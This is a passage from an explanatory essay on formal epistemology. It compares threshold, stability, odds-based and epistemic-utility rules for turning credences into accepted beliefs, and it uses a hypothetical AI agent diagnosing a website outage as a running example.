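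One of their constructions also helps an agent that does not know how many claims it will make. The agent can treat 1 − r as an allowance for error and assign half of it to the first claim, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third, and so on. The total never exceeds the allowance, however many claims the agent makes. With r = 0.75, the first claim needs a credence of 0.875, the second 0.9375, and the tenth 0.9998. Few claims about a failing website are that certain, so the agent would soon have to stop adding to its record.

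### Is every threshold arbitrary?

Critics of the Lockean thesis ask why belief should begin at 0.75 and not at 0.74 or 0.76. The choice affects the outage agent, which accepts "none of B1, B2 and B3" at a threshold of 0.75 but not at 0.76.

On Foley's view, we shouldn't expect a principled threshold for belief, because "believes" applies to degrees of confidence in the way that "tall" applies to heights. The logic of the account doesn't depend on one either, since the rules of system O preserve high probability at every threshold. Other defenders let the context set the threshold, or derive it from how bad a false belief is compared with how good a true one is.

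These replies work better for people than for programs. A person can use a vague word, but a program that compares credences with a cut-off needs an exact number, and two programs with different cut-offs can label the same claim differently on the same evidence. An agent can reduce this problem by storing the credence next to the label, so that readers can apply a stricter standard.

### High credence from bare statistics

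Rejecting closure does not answer an objection about single claims. Sometimes the evidence for a claim shows only that it is very likely, without offering a good explanation of the facts or anything like perception or memory. Silva calls this merely statistical evidence. Many philosophers think such evidence can justify high confidence but not belief. If they are right, a high credence is not enough for belief, wherever the threshold lies.

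Lara Buchak presses this objection by connecting belief with blame. Suppose someone stole a phone and only a man and a woman had the opportunity. Statistics about phone thieves may make it far more likely that the man did it, but it seems wrong to believe he did, or to blame him, on that basis alone. An eyewitness's testimony could justify the belief even if it made his guilt no more probable than the statistics did.

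The outage agent's belief in "not B1" has this kind of support. Nobody has checked for B1, the first database fault. Its low credence comes from dividing 0.33 equally among four faults, and the agent would reach the same belief by the same reasoning if B1 were the cause. A clean test of that part of the database would give a different kind of support, because the test would probably have revealed the fault if there were one.

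Kyburg rejected the distinction and held that accepting that a ticket will lose is as rational as accepting any other statistical hypothesis. Olsson suggests another explanation for the unease. He allows that a person may be justified in fully believing that her ticket will lose, but thinks it awkward for her to claim to know it, because knowledge requires reasons that are valid for other people too. In the phone case, this would mean that blame requires knowledge, but that merely believing the man guilty could still be reasonable. Silva notes that philosophers also disagree about whether merely statistical evidence is always or only sometimes insufficient for belief.

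The Lockean can therefore resist the objection, but only by treating a guess from base rates and a test result as equally good grounds for belief whenever they support the same probability. That is a poor policy for an incident record. If 80% of past outages followed a faulty release, an agent with a threshold of 0.75 could write "faulty release" on every ticket without checking a log. It would be right 80% of the time but would never identify an outage with a different cause.

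### Learning what one already accepts

The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb objects to what happens when such an agent learns something. *The Review Paradox* (2013) argues that giving up closure has a cost over time, in addition to the failure of closure at any one moment. Leitgeb, in *The Stability of Belief*, calls this the review argument. Its core is short:

1. An agent accepts X and accepts Y, but does not accept "X and Y".
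2. It then learns for certain that X is true.
3. Now that X is certain, Y and "X and Y" have the same probability.
4. An agent with a threshold must therefore accept both or neither.
5. Before, it accepted only Y, so its accepted claims have changed, although it has learned only what it already accepted.

In the outage example, suppose the agent tests for the first three database faults and finds that none of them occurred. It had already accepted "not B1", "not B2" and "not B3", and even their conjunction, which had a credence of 0.7525. Conditioning on the three results in turn raises its credence in A, that the release caused the outage, from 0.60 to 0.65, then 0.72, then 0.60/0.7525, or about 0.80. The agent now accepts A, although each test only confirmed something it had already accepted.

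Confirmation can also force an agent to withdraw a claim it had accepted, as happened with "none of B3, B4 and C" after a test cleared B1 and B2.

Whether this is a defect depends on what acceptance means. If accepting "not B1" settles the matter, a test that confirms it should change nothing. A Lockean can reply that the agent still gave B1 a probability of 8.25%, and that when the test ruled B1 out, this probability had to move to the remaining possibilities. An engineer who saw three clean database tests would also suspect the release more strongly. Withdrawing the other claim is reasonable too, because B1 and B2 were two of the three ways it could be true. Both changes follow from ordinary conditioning, but they are a problem for anyone who treats an accepted claim as closed.

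### What an AI system has to track

An AI system that accepts claims by threshold has to reapply the threshold after each new piece of evidence, including evidence that confirms the claims it has already accepted. It must also distinguish the claims it has tested from those it accepted only because they were probable. Otherwise it may later treat its own record of accepted claims as evidence.

A procedure that Olsson defends, following Levi, shows the danger. The agent accepts one claim at a time, treats it as certain and recalculates the other probabilities before accepting the next. In a million-ticket lottery with a threshold of 0.99, this prevents a contradiction. The agent can rule out tickets until 99 remain, when each has a 98/99 chance of losing, or about 0.9899, which is below the threshold.

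The outage agent would not stop in time. If it ruled out B1, B2 and B3 in this way, its credence would rise to 0.80 in A and be 0.89 in "not B4". After accepting "not B4", it would have a credence of 0.90 in "not C". Accepting that too would make it certain that the release was to blame, though it had not run any tests. In the lottery the remaining tickets share the freed probability equally, but in the outage most of it goes to A.

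Each entry in the record therefore needs its credence and its source, such as a test, a base rate or an inference from other entries. The system also needs information about how the entries depend on one another. For the outage, the credences of the six causes are enough, because they determine the probability of any claim about which one occurred. With many separate yes-or-no questions, a complete record is infeasible, so the system would have to use a running total of error probabilities, which overstates the overall risk of error when the claims share a source.

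## Keeping closure: stability and odds rules

Other philosophers keep closure and change the rule of acceptance. If an agent accepts whatever follows from its accepted claims taken together, everything it accepts follows from a single strongest claim. For the outage agent, this claim lists the causes it still takes seriously, such as "A or B". An acceptance rule only has to determine which causes stay on the list. As long as at least one does, the accepted claims can all be true together, however many there are.

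The two best-known rules of this kind come from Hannes Leitgeb, who also made the review argument, and from Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly. The two rules give the same answer for an outage with three possible causes, but very different answers once the agent distinguishes the four database faults.

### Stable propositions

Leitgeb requires the strongest accepted proposition to be stable. A proposition is stable if its probability stays above a threshold t given any evidence logically compatible with it, where t is at least 0.5 and below 1. New evidence may lower an agent's confidence in a stable proposition, but not to t or below unless it contradicts the proposition.

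Checking whether a claim is stable only requires considering the worst possible evidence against it. That evidence eliminates every possibility in which the claim is true except the least probable one, and eliminates none of those in which it is false. For "A or B", the worst evidence is the discovery that the release did not cause the outage. That leaves B at 0.33 and C at 0.07, so the probability of "A or B" falls from 0.93 to 0.33/0.40 = 0.825. "A or B" is therefore stable at a threshold of 0.75. A alone is not stable, because its initial probability of 0.60 is already below the threshold.

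The same reasoning gives a general test. Let S be a set of possibilities, m the probability of the least probable one in S, and r the total probability outside S. The worst evidence leaves S with a probability of m/(m + r), which is above t exactly when

r < (1 − t)/t × m

At a threshold of 0.75, the factor (1 − t)/t is one third. "A or B" passes because 0.07 is less than a third of 0.33.

Several propositions can pass this test, but of any two that do, one entails the other. A strongest stable proposition therefore always exists when there are finitely many possibilities. Under the strict stability rule, the agent accepts that proposition and everything that follows from it. When the outage has three possible causes, the agent accepts "A or B".

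### A threshold that depends on the credences

The Lockean thesis and closure conflict when the threshold is fixed in advance. Leitgeb resolves this by making the threshold depend on the agent's credences, setting it equal to the probability of a stable proposition. For the outage agent, that probability is 0.93. The only claims with a credence of at least 0.93 are "A or B" and the certainties, and these are also the only claims that follow from "A or B". The agent therefore satisfies both the Lockean thesis and closure.

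This works for any stable S. If a claim X does not follow from S, then X is false in at least one possibility in S, so its probability is at most 1 − m. Because S is stable, r is smaller than m, so 1 − m is smaller than 1 − r, which is the probability of S. X therefore falls below the threshold. Every claim that does follow from S is at least as probable as S, so it meets the threshold.

In a fair lottery, any set that leaves out a ticket fails the test, because the omitted ticket is as probable as each ticket in the set. So the threshold rises to 1, and the agent accepts only that some ticket will win. It avoids Kyburg's contradiction by suspending judgment about each ticket.

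Leitgeb later adopted a more permissive view, the Humean thesis, which Mierzewski (2025) distinguishes from the strict rule in *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability*. Under the Humean thesis, an agent's strongest accepted claim must be stable but need not be the strongest stable proposition available. Leitgeb also suggests that the threshold for stability can always be 0.5, separate from the threshold for acceptance. For the outage agent, A is stable at 0.5 because the 0.40 probability outside A is less than A's 0.60. The agent may accept A, with an acceptance threshold of 0.60. It may instead accept only "A or B", with a threshold of 0.93, or only certainties.

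The choice depends on the context, including what is at stake and what the agent is paying attention to. An agent deciding which log to open first could settle for A, while one about to delete the network logs might insist on certainty. The Humean thesis rules out some combinations of credences and accepted claims, but it doesn't derive the accepted claims from the credences, so a program that follows it still needs some other way to choose them.

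### The odds-threshold rule

Lin and Kelly (2012), in *Propositional Reasoning that Tracks Probabilistic Reasoning*, compare each possibility with the most probable one. Under their odds-threshold rule, the agent discards each possibility that is too improbable relative to the leader, and accepts that the truth lies among those that remain. Douven and Rott (2018), in *From Probabilities to Categorical Beliefs*, put the rule on the same scale as the others. The agent keeps a possibility with probability p if

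p / (probability of the leader) > (1 − t)/t

With a threshold of 0.75, the agent keeps every possibility that is more than a third as probable as the most probable one, A. It keeps B, which is 0.55 times as probable as A, and discards C, which is 0.12 times as probable. It therefore accepts "A or B".

Isaac Levi had described the odds rule earlier but rejected it because it lacked a justification in decision theory. His own partition-based rule balances the risk of error against the value of information. Lin and Kelly defend the odds rule by appealing to how its users revise their beliefs.

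The rules give different results when the agent divides B into its four faults. Each fault has a credence of 0.0825, about 0.14 times that of A. Under the odds rule, the agent discards all four along with C and accepts A, the faulty release, at a credence of 0.60. A fixed threshold combined with closure led to the same conclusion. The odds rule keeps the agent from contradicting itself, but the agent can still accept a claim it considers 40% likely to be false.

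The rule sets no minimum credence for the strongest accepted claim. Suppose one cause has a credence of 0.04 and 96 others have 0.01 each. Each of the others is a quarter as probable as the first, so the agent discards them all and accepts the first, which it thinks has a 96% chance of being wrong.

Under the stability rule, the agent with six causes accepts only propositions it is certain of. Its credence in "not C" is still 0.93, but evidence that eliminated every cause except B1 and C would reduce that credence to 0.0825/0.1525, or about 0.54, so "not C" fails the test. A more detailed list of causes has made the agent give up its belief that the network is not at fault, although it has learned nothing new about the outage.

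### Dependence on the partition

Both rules therefore depend on the partition. The table shows the outage agent's strongest accepted claim for four partitions at a threshold of 0.75. All four leave the credences in A, B and C unchanged.

| How the agent divides the possibilities | Stability rule | Odds rule |
|---|---|---|
| Three causes | "A or B" (0.93) | "A or B" (0.93) |
| B divided into four faults | Certainties only | A (0.60) |
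| Every cause divided by an unrelated coin toss | Certainties only | "A or B" (0.93) |
| A divided into 60 equally likely code changes | Certainties only | B (0.33) |

The coin toss example adapts an objection from Staffel's *Beliefs, buses and lotteries* (2015). Suppose the agent starts to wonder whether a coin in another room landed heads. The three possible causes of the outage become six possibilities, such as "B and heads" at 0.165. The 0.07 outside "A or B" is now more than a third of the least probable possibility inside it, so "A or B" is no longer stable. The toss has no bearing on the outage, but the agent has to give up its diagnosis for as long as it considers the toss.

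The odds rule avoids this problem. Each cause stays on the list if at least one of its new possibilities does, and its most probable possibility pairs it with the more probable result of the toss. The same is true of the leading cause, so the ratio between these two possibilities is the same as the ratio between the causes before the toss was added. The agent's verdict on the causes therefore doesn't change. This holds for any added question that is independent of the causes, whether or not its answers are equally likely.

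But the odds rule does worse in the last row. When the agent lists 60 code changes separately, each has a credence of 0.01, and the database failure becomes the most probable hypothesis at 0.33. The agent rejects all the code changes and the network fault, and concludes that the database failed. It accepts a claim at 0.33 while rejecting "the release was the cause" at 0.60. Leitgeb's approach rules this out, because an agent with an acceptance threshold accepts every claim that is at least as probable as one it accepts. Douven and Rott reply that some philosophers won't count this as an advantage, since they think no degree of probability makes it rational to believe that a lottery ticket will lose.

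Leitgeb accepts the dependence on the partition. On his view, the possibilities are answers to whatever question the agent is asking, rather than complete descriptions of the world, and in everyday contexts people reason with a few salient alternatives. Lin and Kelly also relate acceptance to a question. On this view, an agent that asks which team to call has three possibilities, while one that asks which repair script to run has six, so it would be unsurprising if they accepted different things.

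Douven and Rott object that beliefs last longer than questions. People store convictions in long-term memory and expect them to fit what they say on other occasions, and someone caught in a contradiction can't excuse it just by saying the context has changed. A question can also involve many possibilities. They cite a study that predicted dementia from six risk factors with three levels each, which gives 1,458 possibilities when combined with the presence or absence of dementia.

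Leitgeb's reply seems adequate for an agent that answers one question and then stops, but less convincing for one that keeps a record, because the record remains after the question has been answered. If a triage program stores "not C" and a repair program with a longer list reads it, the repair program will use a premise that its own rule would not let it accept. The programs could avoid this by storing the partition with each claim and rechecking the claim whenever the partition changes, but then they would have to keep the credences too.

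### How often the agent accepts anything uncertain

The stability rule left the outage agent with only certainties in three of the four rows. Douven and Rott tested whether this is typical. They drew credences at random, so that every way of dividing 100% among a given number of possibilities was equally likely, and checked whether each rule permitted at least one belief with a probability below 1. They made between one million and ten million draws for each number of possibilities. The table gives their results for a threshold of 0.9. "Lockean" means the simple threshold rule without closure.

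| Number of possibilities | Lockean | Odds | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 39% | 18% |
| 10 | 100% | 94% | 13% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 12% |

Douven and Rott also proved that the figure for stability does not fall to zero as the number of possibilities grows. It stays above roughly (1 − t)/t, which is about 11% at a threshold of 0.9 and 1% at 0.99. Switching to the Humean thesis with the same stability threshold would not raise the figures, because they already count every case in which some stable proposition is less than certain.

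Even the 12% figure overstates how often the stability rule yields a useful conclusion. With 1,000 possibilities, in about 96% of the successful cases the agent could rule out only the least probable one, leaving 999 open.

The scores of the other two rules are less impressive than they look, for a similar reason. Among 1,000 possibilities, at least one must have a probability of 0.001 or less, so a Lockean agent always has something to accept. The odds rule's score doesn't measure whether the strongest accepted claim is probable. Douven and Rott also tried a version of the odds rule that required this claim to pass the probability threshold. They found it far too sceptical, especially at low thresholds, because the possibilities it didn't discard often had a low total probability.

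Randomly generated credences are a questionable way to test rules meant for an agent that has already investigated a question. Douven and Rott justify using them by arguing that, before any evidence, a rational person's credences are no more likely to lie in one region than in another. But in a random draw over 1,000 possibilities, the most probable one has an average credence of only about 0.0075. Someone with such credences has almost no idea what the answer is, and perhaps should not accept much. Evidence tends to produce the pattern that stability requires, with a few serious candidates and a large drop in credence to everything else. If two causes have credences of 0.62 and 0.35 and the other 998 share 0.03, "one of these two" is stable at 0.9.

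The problem remains even when the agent is well informed. Suppose it has checked 20 independent claims and has a credence of 0.95 in each. The most probable combination of true and false claims is that all 20 are true, at 0.36, but the combinations with exactly one false claim have a total probability of 0.38. At a threshold of 0.75 or 0.9, the strongest stable proposition is that the 20 claims are not all false, so the agent can't accept any of the claims individually. Under the odds rule, it accepts all 20 because each combination with one error is only about 0.05 times as probable as the combination with none. It then treats the conjunction of all 20 claims as settled, even though that conjunction is probably false.

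This is a version of the preface paradox, and it supports Douven and Rott's concession that the odds rule doesn't solve that paradox on its own. The stability rule solves it, but only by allowing the author to assert almost nothing.

The threshold of 0.9 is also open to dispute. With a stability threshold of 0.5, as Leitgeb suggests, all three rules permit an uncertain belief in practically every random case. The belief may still be very weak. At this threshold, each possibility that a stable proposition leaves open must be more probable than all the possibilities it rules out combined. If the proposition has a probability of 0.93, each must therefore exceed 0.07, so it can leave open at most 13 possibilities. At a stability threshold of 0.75, each must exceed 0.21, and the maximum is four. Drawing on work by Gerhard Schurz, Douven and Rott similarly conclude that an agent cannot combine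 a large number of possibilities with a moderate threshold for belief.

### Revising accepted claims

An agent that stores accepted claims can respond to new evidence in two ways. It can condition its credences on the evidence and apply the acceptance rule again, or it can revise the accepted claims directly, without using the credences. Lin and Kelly say that an acceptance rule tracks conditioning if both procedures always give the same result. They want an agent to be able to "kick away the underlying probabilities" and still accept what it would have accepted by calculating with them.

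Combining a fixed threshold with closure can make an agent drop a belief that has become more probable, even when the combination doesn't lead to a contradiction. Lin and Kelly describe an unfair lottery in which ticket 1 has a 1/2 chance of winning and tickets 2 and 3 have 1/4 each. At a threshold of 0.75, the agent accepts that ticket 2 will lose and that ticket 3 will lose, and therefore that ticket 1 will win. The organisers then withdraw ticket 3, which raises ticket 1's chance to 2/3. But the agent has to stop believing that ticket 1 will win, because neither this claim nor "ticket 2 will lose" now reaches 0.75.

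Using different thresholds for different claims can prevent this but creates another problem. The agent might refuse to accept that ticket 2 will lose, even though it would accept this after learning that ticket 3 had won and also after learning that ticket 3 had lost. Lin and Kelly show that with three or more tickets, every combination of thresholds below 1 produces at least one of these problems.

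The standard theory of how to revise accepted claims directly is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. Two of its principles matter here:

- Inclusion: after learning E, the agent accepts nothing that does not follow from E and its earlier accepted claims.
- Preservation: if E is consistent with what the agent already accepts, it keeps all of those claims.

Together they tell the agent to add the evidence to its accepted claims and draw the consequences, unless this would produce a contradiction. But Lin and Kelly prove that if a question has at least three possible answers, no sensible acceptance rule that tracks conditioning satisfies both principles. A sensible rule, in their definition, meets four conditions:

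- It never leads the agent to accept a contradiction.
- Each answer is acceptable across some range of credences, and not just at isolated points.
- Across some range of credences, the agent accepts only that the truth is one of several answers.
- An agent that accepts an answer goes on accepting it if its credences move straight towards certainty in that answer.

These are modest conditions, so the result leaves little room for a rule that combines AGM with exact tracking.

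Lin and Kelly would give up Preservation. They imagine two friends, Nogot and Havit, at most one of whom owns a Ford. Nogot shows some car keys and a driving licence, so he probably owns one. Suppose the credences are 0.60 for Nogot, 0.25 for Havit and 0.15 for nobody. Under the odds rule at 0.75, the agent discards "nobody" and accepts that one of the friends owns a Ford. It then learns that Nogot was pretending. This is consistent with what it accepted, so Preservation requires it to keep that belief and conclude that Havit owns the Ford. But the agent held the belief mainly because of Nogot, and it now gives Havit 0.625 and nobody 0.375. Withdrawing the belief seems right, and the agent does withdraw it under the odds rule.

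The agent can make this revision using only a ranking of the possibilities, without the credences. At 0.75, it ranks one possibility above another if the first is more than three times as probable. "Nogot" then ranks above "nobody", but "Havit" ranks neither above nor below either of them. The agent accepts that the truth is one of the possibilities with nothing ranked above them. When it learns that Nogot has no Ford, it deletes "Nogot" from the ranking. Nothing now ranks above "nobody" or "Havit", so both are open.

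The method, a form of revision that Yoav Shoham proposed in 1987, tracks conditioning because learning that a possibility is false does not change the ratios among the others. Lin and Kelly also prove a converse, that if an agent revises with a ranking of this kind, tracks conditioning and meets the last of the four conditions, the ranking must be based on odds. With three possibilities and a single odds threshold, only 19 rankings can occur, so an agent with limited memory could store one of them and discard the credences. The method requires evidence that eliminates possibilities outright. An ambiguous log entry that only makes B more likely changes the ratios, so the agent would need the credences again.

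The strict stability rule satisfies Preservation but violates Inclusion. Mierzewski gives the example of an urn with four red balls, three green and three blue, from which someone has drawn one ball. With a stability threshold of 0.5, the agent at first accepts only that the ball is one of the three colours, which is certain. If it learns that the ball is not green, the probability of red rises to 4/7 and the agent accepts that the ball is red. This violates Inclusion because the new belief does not follow from the evidence and what the agent accepted before.

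In the same example, the agent would accept "not blue" if it learned that the ball was green, and also if it learned that the ball was not green, because it would then accept "red". Yet it does not accept "not blue" now, although it knows that the ball is either green or not green. Mierzewski suggests that, given Lin and Kelly's theorem, such failures may be unavoidable if an agent is to preserve its accepted claims, and leaves readers to judge how irrational they are.

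The strict rule does not fully meet the demand behind Leitgeb's own review argument either, that learning what one already accepts should change nothing. Suppose the three possible causes of the outage, A, B and C (the network), had credences of 0.72, 0.22 and 0.06. At a threshold of 0.75, the agent would accept "A or B" but not A. If a test then confirmed that the network was not at fault, A would rise to 0.77 and become stable, so the agent would accept it. Under this rule, confirming an accepted claim can add to what the agent accepts but cannot remove anything.

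Leitgeb prefers to keep AGM and rely on the Humean thesis. The stable propositions form a nested series, so when evidence contradicts the agent's strongest accepted claim, the agent can fall back on a weaker one in the series. AGM revision based on this series always leads to a claim that is stable under the new credences, though not necessarily the strongest such claim. In the urn example, the agent would accept only that the ball is red or blue. The drawback is that the acceptance threshold may have to shift whenever evidence arrives. Mierzewski finds it hard to see why such a shift would be rational unless one already has independent reasons to want AGM.

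Mierzewski keeps the strict rule and works out what kind of revision it produces. An agent's way of revising can be written as a table that lists, for each piece of evidence it might receive, the strongest claim it would then accept. Mierzewski proves which of these tables could result from applying the stability rule to some set of credences. The theorem fully describes stable revision without mentioning probabilities. But no ranking of the possibilities can generate these tables, and the theorem's conditions involve intricate comparisons between combinations of possibilities. Mierzewski acknowledges that these conditions can be seen as implicitly encoding facts about probability. An agent that follows the stability rule would therefore probably find it easier to keep its credences than to do without them.

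### Lotteries and statistical evidence

Staffel objects that stability permits beliefs it should forbid, as well as forbidding harmless ones. It should rule out beliefs that rest only on statistical evidence, such as the belief that a lottery ticket will lose. Leitgeb's theory does so in a fair lottery, provided the agent treats each ticket as a separate possibility. It can also explain a well-known case in which a bus hits a parked car at night. If the only evidence is that the blue company runs 90 of the city's 100 buses, the case resembles a fair lottery among buses, and "a blue bus did it" is not stable. If a 90% reliable witness reports a blue bus, it is natural to consider just two possibilities, blue and red, and the claim is then stable at a threshold of 0.5.

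The explanation fails when the chances are uneven. Staffel considers a lottery whose six tickets have chances of 0.50, 0.30, 0.11, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01. At a stability threshold of 0.5, the strongest stable proposition is that ticket 1 or ticket 2 will win. So the owner of ticket 3 may believe that it will lose, although it has an 11% chance of winning. The owner of a ticket in a fair thousand-ticket lottery may not believe that their ticket will lose. The same chances could apply to six football spectators, one of whom jumped the fence, when the only evidence is the proportion of fence-jumpers in each person's section. The agent could then clear four of them on statistics alone. The odds rule at 0.75 gives the same verdicts in both cases.

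Leitgeb could reply that the context raises the threshold to 1 whenever someone considers a lottery or relies on bare statistics. Staffel answers that the context, rather than stability, would then explain why belief is ruled out in these cases. The theory might still provide a necessary condition for belief, with the context determining which of the stable candidates is believed. But the coin toss counts against this too, because it makes the theory forbid a belief that seems reasonable and that the context permits. Staffel concludes that Leitgeb must either deny that the theory describes ordinary belief or add further conditions that leave stability with nothing to explain.

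The first option is easier for the designer of an AI system to accept than for a philosopher. A designer can define a status such as "no compatible evidence will bring this down to 0.75" and use it where it helps, without claiming that it matches what people mean by belief. But the objection about statistics still applies, because both rules take only credences as input, whatever their source.

Pettigrew (2015), in *Pluralism about Belief States*, questions whether there is only one kind of yes-or-no belief, as the search for a single rule assumes. Leitgeb argues that only stable belief can play all the roles and satisfy all the norms he lists for belief. Pettigrew replies that if there are yes-or-no states in addition to credences, there may be several kinds, each of which plays some of the roles and satisfies some of the norms. He argues that the usual reasons for having such states support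 several kinds just as well as they support one.

For the outage agent, this would mean using more than one label. It could mark A as a working hypothesis, to decide what to test first, and "A or B" as a finding that other programs may build on. A claim at 0.60 is good enough for a working hypothesis, and a stable claim at 0.93 is better suited to be a finding. The labels would need separate rules, and the software would have to prevent other programs that read the record from using a working hypothesis as a premise.

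## Acceptance as a trade-off between truth and error

Threshold, stability and odds rules all need a number, such as 0.75, but they don't explain why an agent should use it. One way to explain the number is to treat acceptance as a choice under uncertainty and score its results. In the 1890s the philosopher William James observed that anyone who seeks knowledge has two aims, to believe truths and to avoid errors. An agent could avoid missing any truths by accepting everything, or avoid all errors by accepting nothing, so a sensible agent has to balance the two aims. Epistemic utility is a score for beliefs that weighs these aims against each other and ignores practical gain.

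### Deriving the threshold

Suppose that accepting a true claim earns T points, accepting a false one costs F points, and suspending judgment earns nothing. An agent with credence p in a claim can then expect the following score from accepting it:

p × T − (1 − p) × F

The expected score of accepting is above 0 exactly when p is greater than the threshold, F/(T + F). At the threshold, accepting and suspending are equally good. With T = 1 and F = 3, the threshold is 3/4. The outage agent's threshold of 0.75 therefore amounts to a judgment that an error is three times as bad as a truth is good. Accepting "A or B", with its credence of 0.93, has an expected score of 0.93 − 0.21 = 0.72. Accepting A has an expected score of 0.60 − 1.20 = −0.60, so the agent does better to suspend judgment about A.

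The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) names the theorem behind this result after Carl Hempel, Kenny Easwaran and Kevin Dorst. In 1962, Hempel gave truth and error equal weight, which puts the threshold at 0.5. Easwaran and Dorst leave the weights open. They prove that an agent maximizes its expected total score over all claims by accepting every claim with a credence above F/(T + F) and none with a credence below it. This is the Lockean thesis, except that the agent may either accept or not accept a claim whose credence is exactly at the threshold.

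Dorst points out in *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy* that Hempel did not arrive at the Lockean thesis, because he also required beliefs to be closed under logical consequence. Dorst drops this requirement because he wants the rules for belief to follow from the aim of accuracy alone, and he argues that closure does not follow from that aim.

Easwaran and Dorst use the theorem in opposite ways. Dorst starts from credences and concludes that belief is just sufficient confidence. Easwaran starts from yes-or-no beliefs and treats probabilities as a convenient summary of them. If an agent's beliefs maximize expected score under some assignment of probabilities, then no other set of beliefs is certain to score higher. Easwaran's approach suits a system whose credences are hard to measure, such as a language model, because an engineer can apply this test to the accepted claims alone.

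### Why the scores do not favour closure

Adding up scores claim by claim lets the agent decide about each claim separately, and a conjunction is just one more claim.

For the outage agent, accepting "not C" has an expected score of 0.72, and accepting each of "not B1" to "not B4" has an expected score of 0.67, for a total of 3.40. Together these five claims entail A, so closure requires the agent to accept A too, which would reduce the expected total to 2.80. An agent that maximizes expected score therefore violates closure by accepting the five claims but not A.

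The same arithmetic can favour beliefs that cannot all be true. In a fair lottery with five tickets, an agent that believes of each ticket that it will lose is certain to be right four times and wrong once. With T = 1 and F = 3, it scores 4 − 3 = 1 whichever ticket wins, and it would score 0 if it suspended judgment about every ticket. It therefore does better by holding all five beliefs, even though it knows that one is false. With a larger penalty for error, the same result holds if the lottery has enough tickets.

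Some logical requirements still hold. If a false belief loses more points than a true one gains, believing both X and "not X" loses points in every situation, so suspending judgment on both is always better. Easwaran also shows that an agent should believe whatever follows from any single claim it believes. If it believes X but not a weaker claim Y that X entails, replacing X with Y would score at least as well in every situation, and better when Y is true and X is false. No such argument works for claims that follow only from two beliefs taken together.

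The result assumes that the scores can be added up, so a critic could object that the value of a belief depends on what else the agent believes. Dorst replies that his conclusion does not need this assumption. He imagines an agent that considers claims one at a time. When it reaches the last claim, it compares its beliefs with and without that claim, which gives a threshold. Since the order should not affect what it is rational to believe, Dorst concludes that every claim has such a threshold.

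This argument relies on the assumption that each true claim adds a fixed amount to the score and each false claim subtracts a fixed amount. A score for the whole set may not work that way. Suppose a report earns one point per claim if every claim in it is true, and loses three points otherwise. The outage agent's five claims then have an expected score of 5 × 0.60 − 3 × 0.40 = 1.80. Adding A raises this to 2.40, because A is true whenever the other five claims are. Under an all-or-nothing score, the agent can always add what its claims jointly entail without further risk. Whether epistemic utility supports closure therefore depends on whether the agent scores its claims separately or together, and an agent that aims to believe truths and avoid errors could do either.

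### Planned beliefs and bets

The derivation also applies to what an agent plans to believe after receiving evidence. *Dutch Strategies, Accuracy-Dominance, Lockean Beliefs, and their Plannings* (Rooyakkers, 2025) considers an agent that knows which pieces of evidence it might receive and chooses a set of beliefs for each. The plan with the highest expected score is to believe every claim that is probable enough given the evidence. A plan's score in any situation is the score of the beliefs it would produce there, so the agent can find the best beliefs for each piece of evidence separately. Rooyakkers simplifies the scoring by treating every claim the agent does not believe as disbelieved, which would put the threshold at 0.5. If suspending judgment scores 0 instead, the same reasoning gives a threshold of F/(T + F).

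The outage agent might plan to undo the release and see whether the site recovers. If it recovers, the agent will believe A. If it stays down, the credence in B rises to 0.825, so the agent will believe B. With T = 1 and F = 3, the first case contributes 0.60 to the expected score. In the second case, the cause is either B, which scores 1, or C, which scores −3, so this case contributes 0.33 − 3 × 0.07 = 0.12. The plan's expected score is therefore 0.72. Without the test, the agent's best option is to suspend judgment on A and on B, which scores 0.

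Rooyakkers also gives a betting argument, building on work by the philosopher Daniel Rothschild. Suppose a ticket pays a dollar if a claim is true. An agent that believes the claim is willing to buy the ticket at the threshold price, here 75 cents, and an agent that doesn't believe it is willing to sell at that price. Rothschild proved that an agent who bets this way can avoid a guaranteed loss if and only if its beliefs fit some assignment of probabilities in the way the Lockean thesis requires.

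Changes of mind complicate the argument. Suppose the agent believes "not B1" and buys a ticket on it for 75 cents. It then finds clear evidence of the first database fault, believes B1, and buys a ticket on that for another 75 cents. The tickets cost $1.50 together and only one can pay out, so the agent is certain to lose 50 cents, even though it did nothing wrong in responding to evidence. Rooyakkers therefore applies the test to plans and not to actual changes of belief. The agent bets now on the propositions it would believe after each possible result, and each bet is called off if its result does not occur.

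An agent fails this test if it believes "not C" and plans to believe C whatever a network test shows. The belief and the plan could each be reasonable alone, but together they guarantee a loss. Rooyakkers proves that the agent avoids guaranteed losses exactly when a single assignment of probabilities fits both its beliefs and its plans. That assignment need not match the agent's own credences, so the betting argument establishes less than the argument from expected scores. An agent could be 60% confident of A, believe and plan as if it were 90% confident, and never face a guaranteed loss.

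### Levi's rule for whole answers

A weakness of giving every truth the same score is that most truths are not worth having. In one of Dorst's examples, a physicist who wants to know whether black holes destroy information learns that a garbage disposal destroys spoons. Isaac Levi, whose partition-based rule was discussed earlier, made the value of information part of the score. He changed James's advice to believe truth and shun error to "Seek Valuable Information! Shun Error!", a section heading in Levi (2004).

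Levi scores whole answers to a question, such as "A or B" in reply to "What caused the outage?" The agent first gives each possibility a share of information, which measures how much the agent would learn by ruling that possibility out. The shares add up to 1. An answer earns q times the total share of the possibilities it rules out, plus 1 point if it is true. The number q represents the agent's boldness and lies between 0 and 1, which ensures that no false answer can score higher than a true one.

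The rule for acceptance follows directly. When the agent rules out a possibility, its expected score falls by the probability of that possibility and rises by q times its share. The agent should therefore reject a possibility when

probability < q × share of information

The agent accepts that the truth lies among the remaining possibilities, and it accepts everything that follows from this. Its accepted claims are closed under logical consequence because it chooses a single answer and never has to combine separately accepted claims.

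Suppose the outage agent sets q at 0.4 and gives its three causes equal shares. It rejects any cause with a probability below 0.4/3, or about 0.133. It therefore rejects C and accepts "A or B", which has an expected score of 0.93 + 0.133 = 1.063. Accepting A alone would score 0.60 + 0.267 = 0.867, and ruling nothing out would score 1.

In a fair lottery with n tickets, each ticket's probability and share are both 1/n. No ticket's probability falls below q/n, so the agent rules none out. However large the lottery is, the agent accepts only that some ticket will win. It avoids Kyburg's contradiction for the intuitive reason that nothing distinguishes one ticket from another.

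When the agent divides B into four faults and gives all six causes equal shares, the cut-off at q = 0.4 falls to 0.067. C, at 0.07, now survives, and the agent accepts nothing uncertain. A small change in boldness alters this result considerably:

| Boldness (q) | Three causes | B divided into four faults |
|---|---|---|
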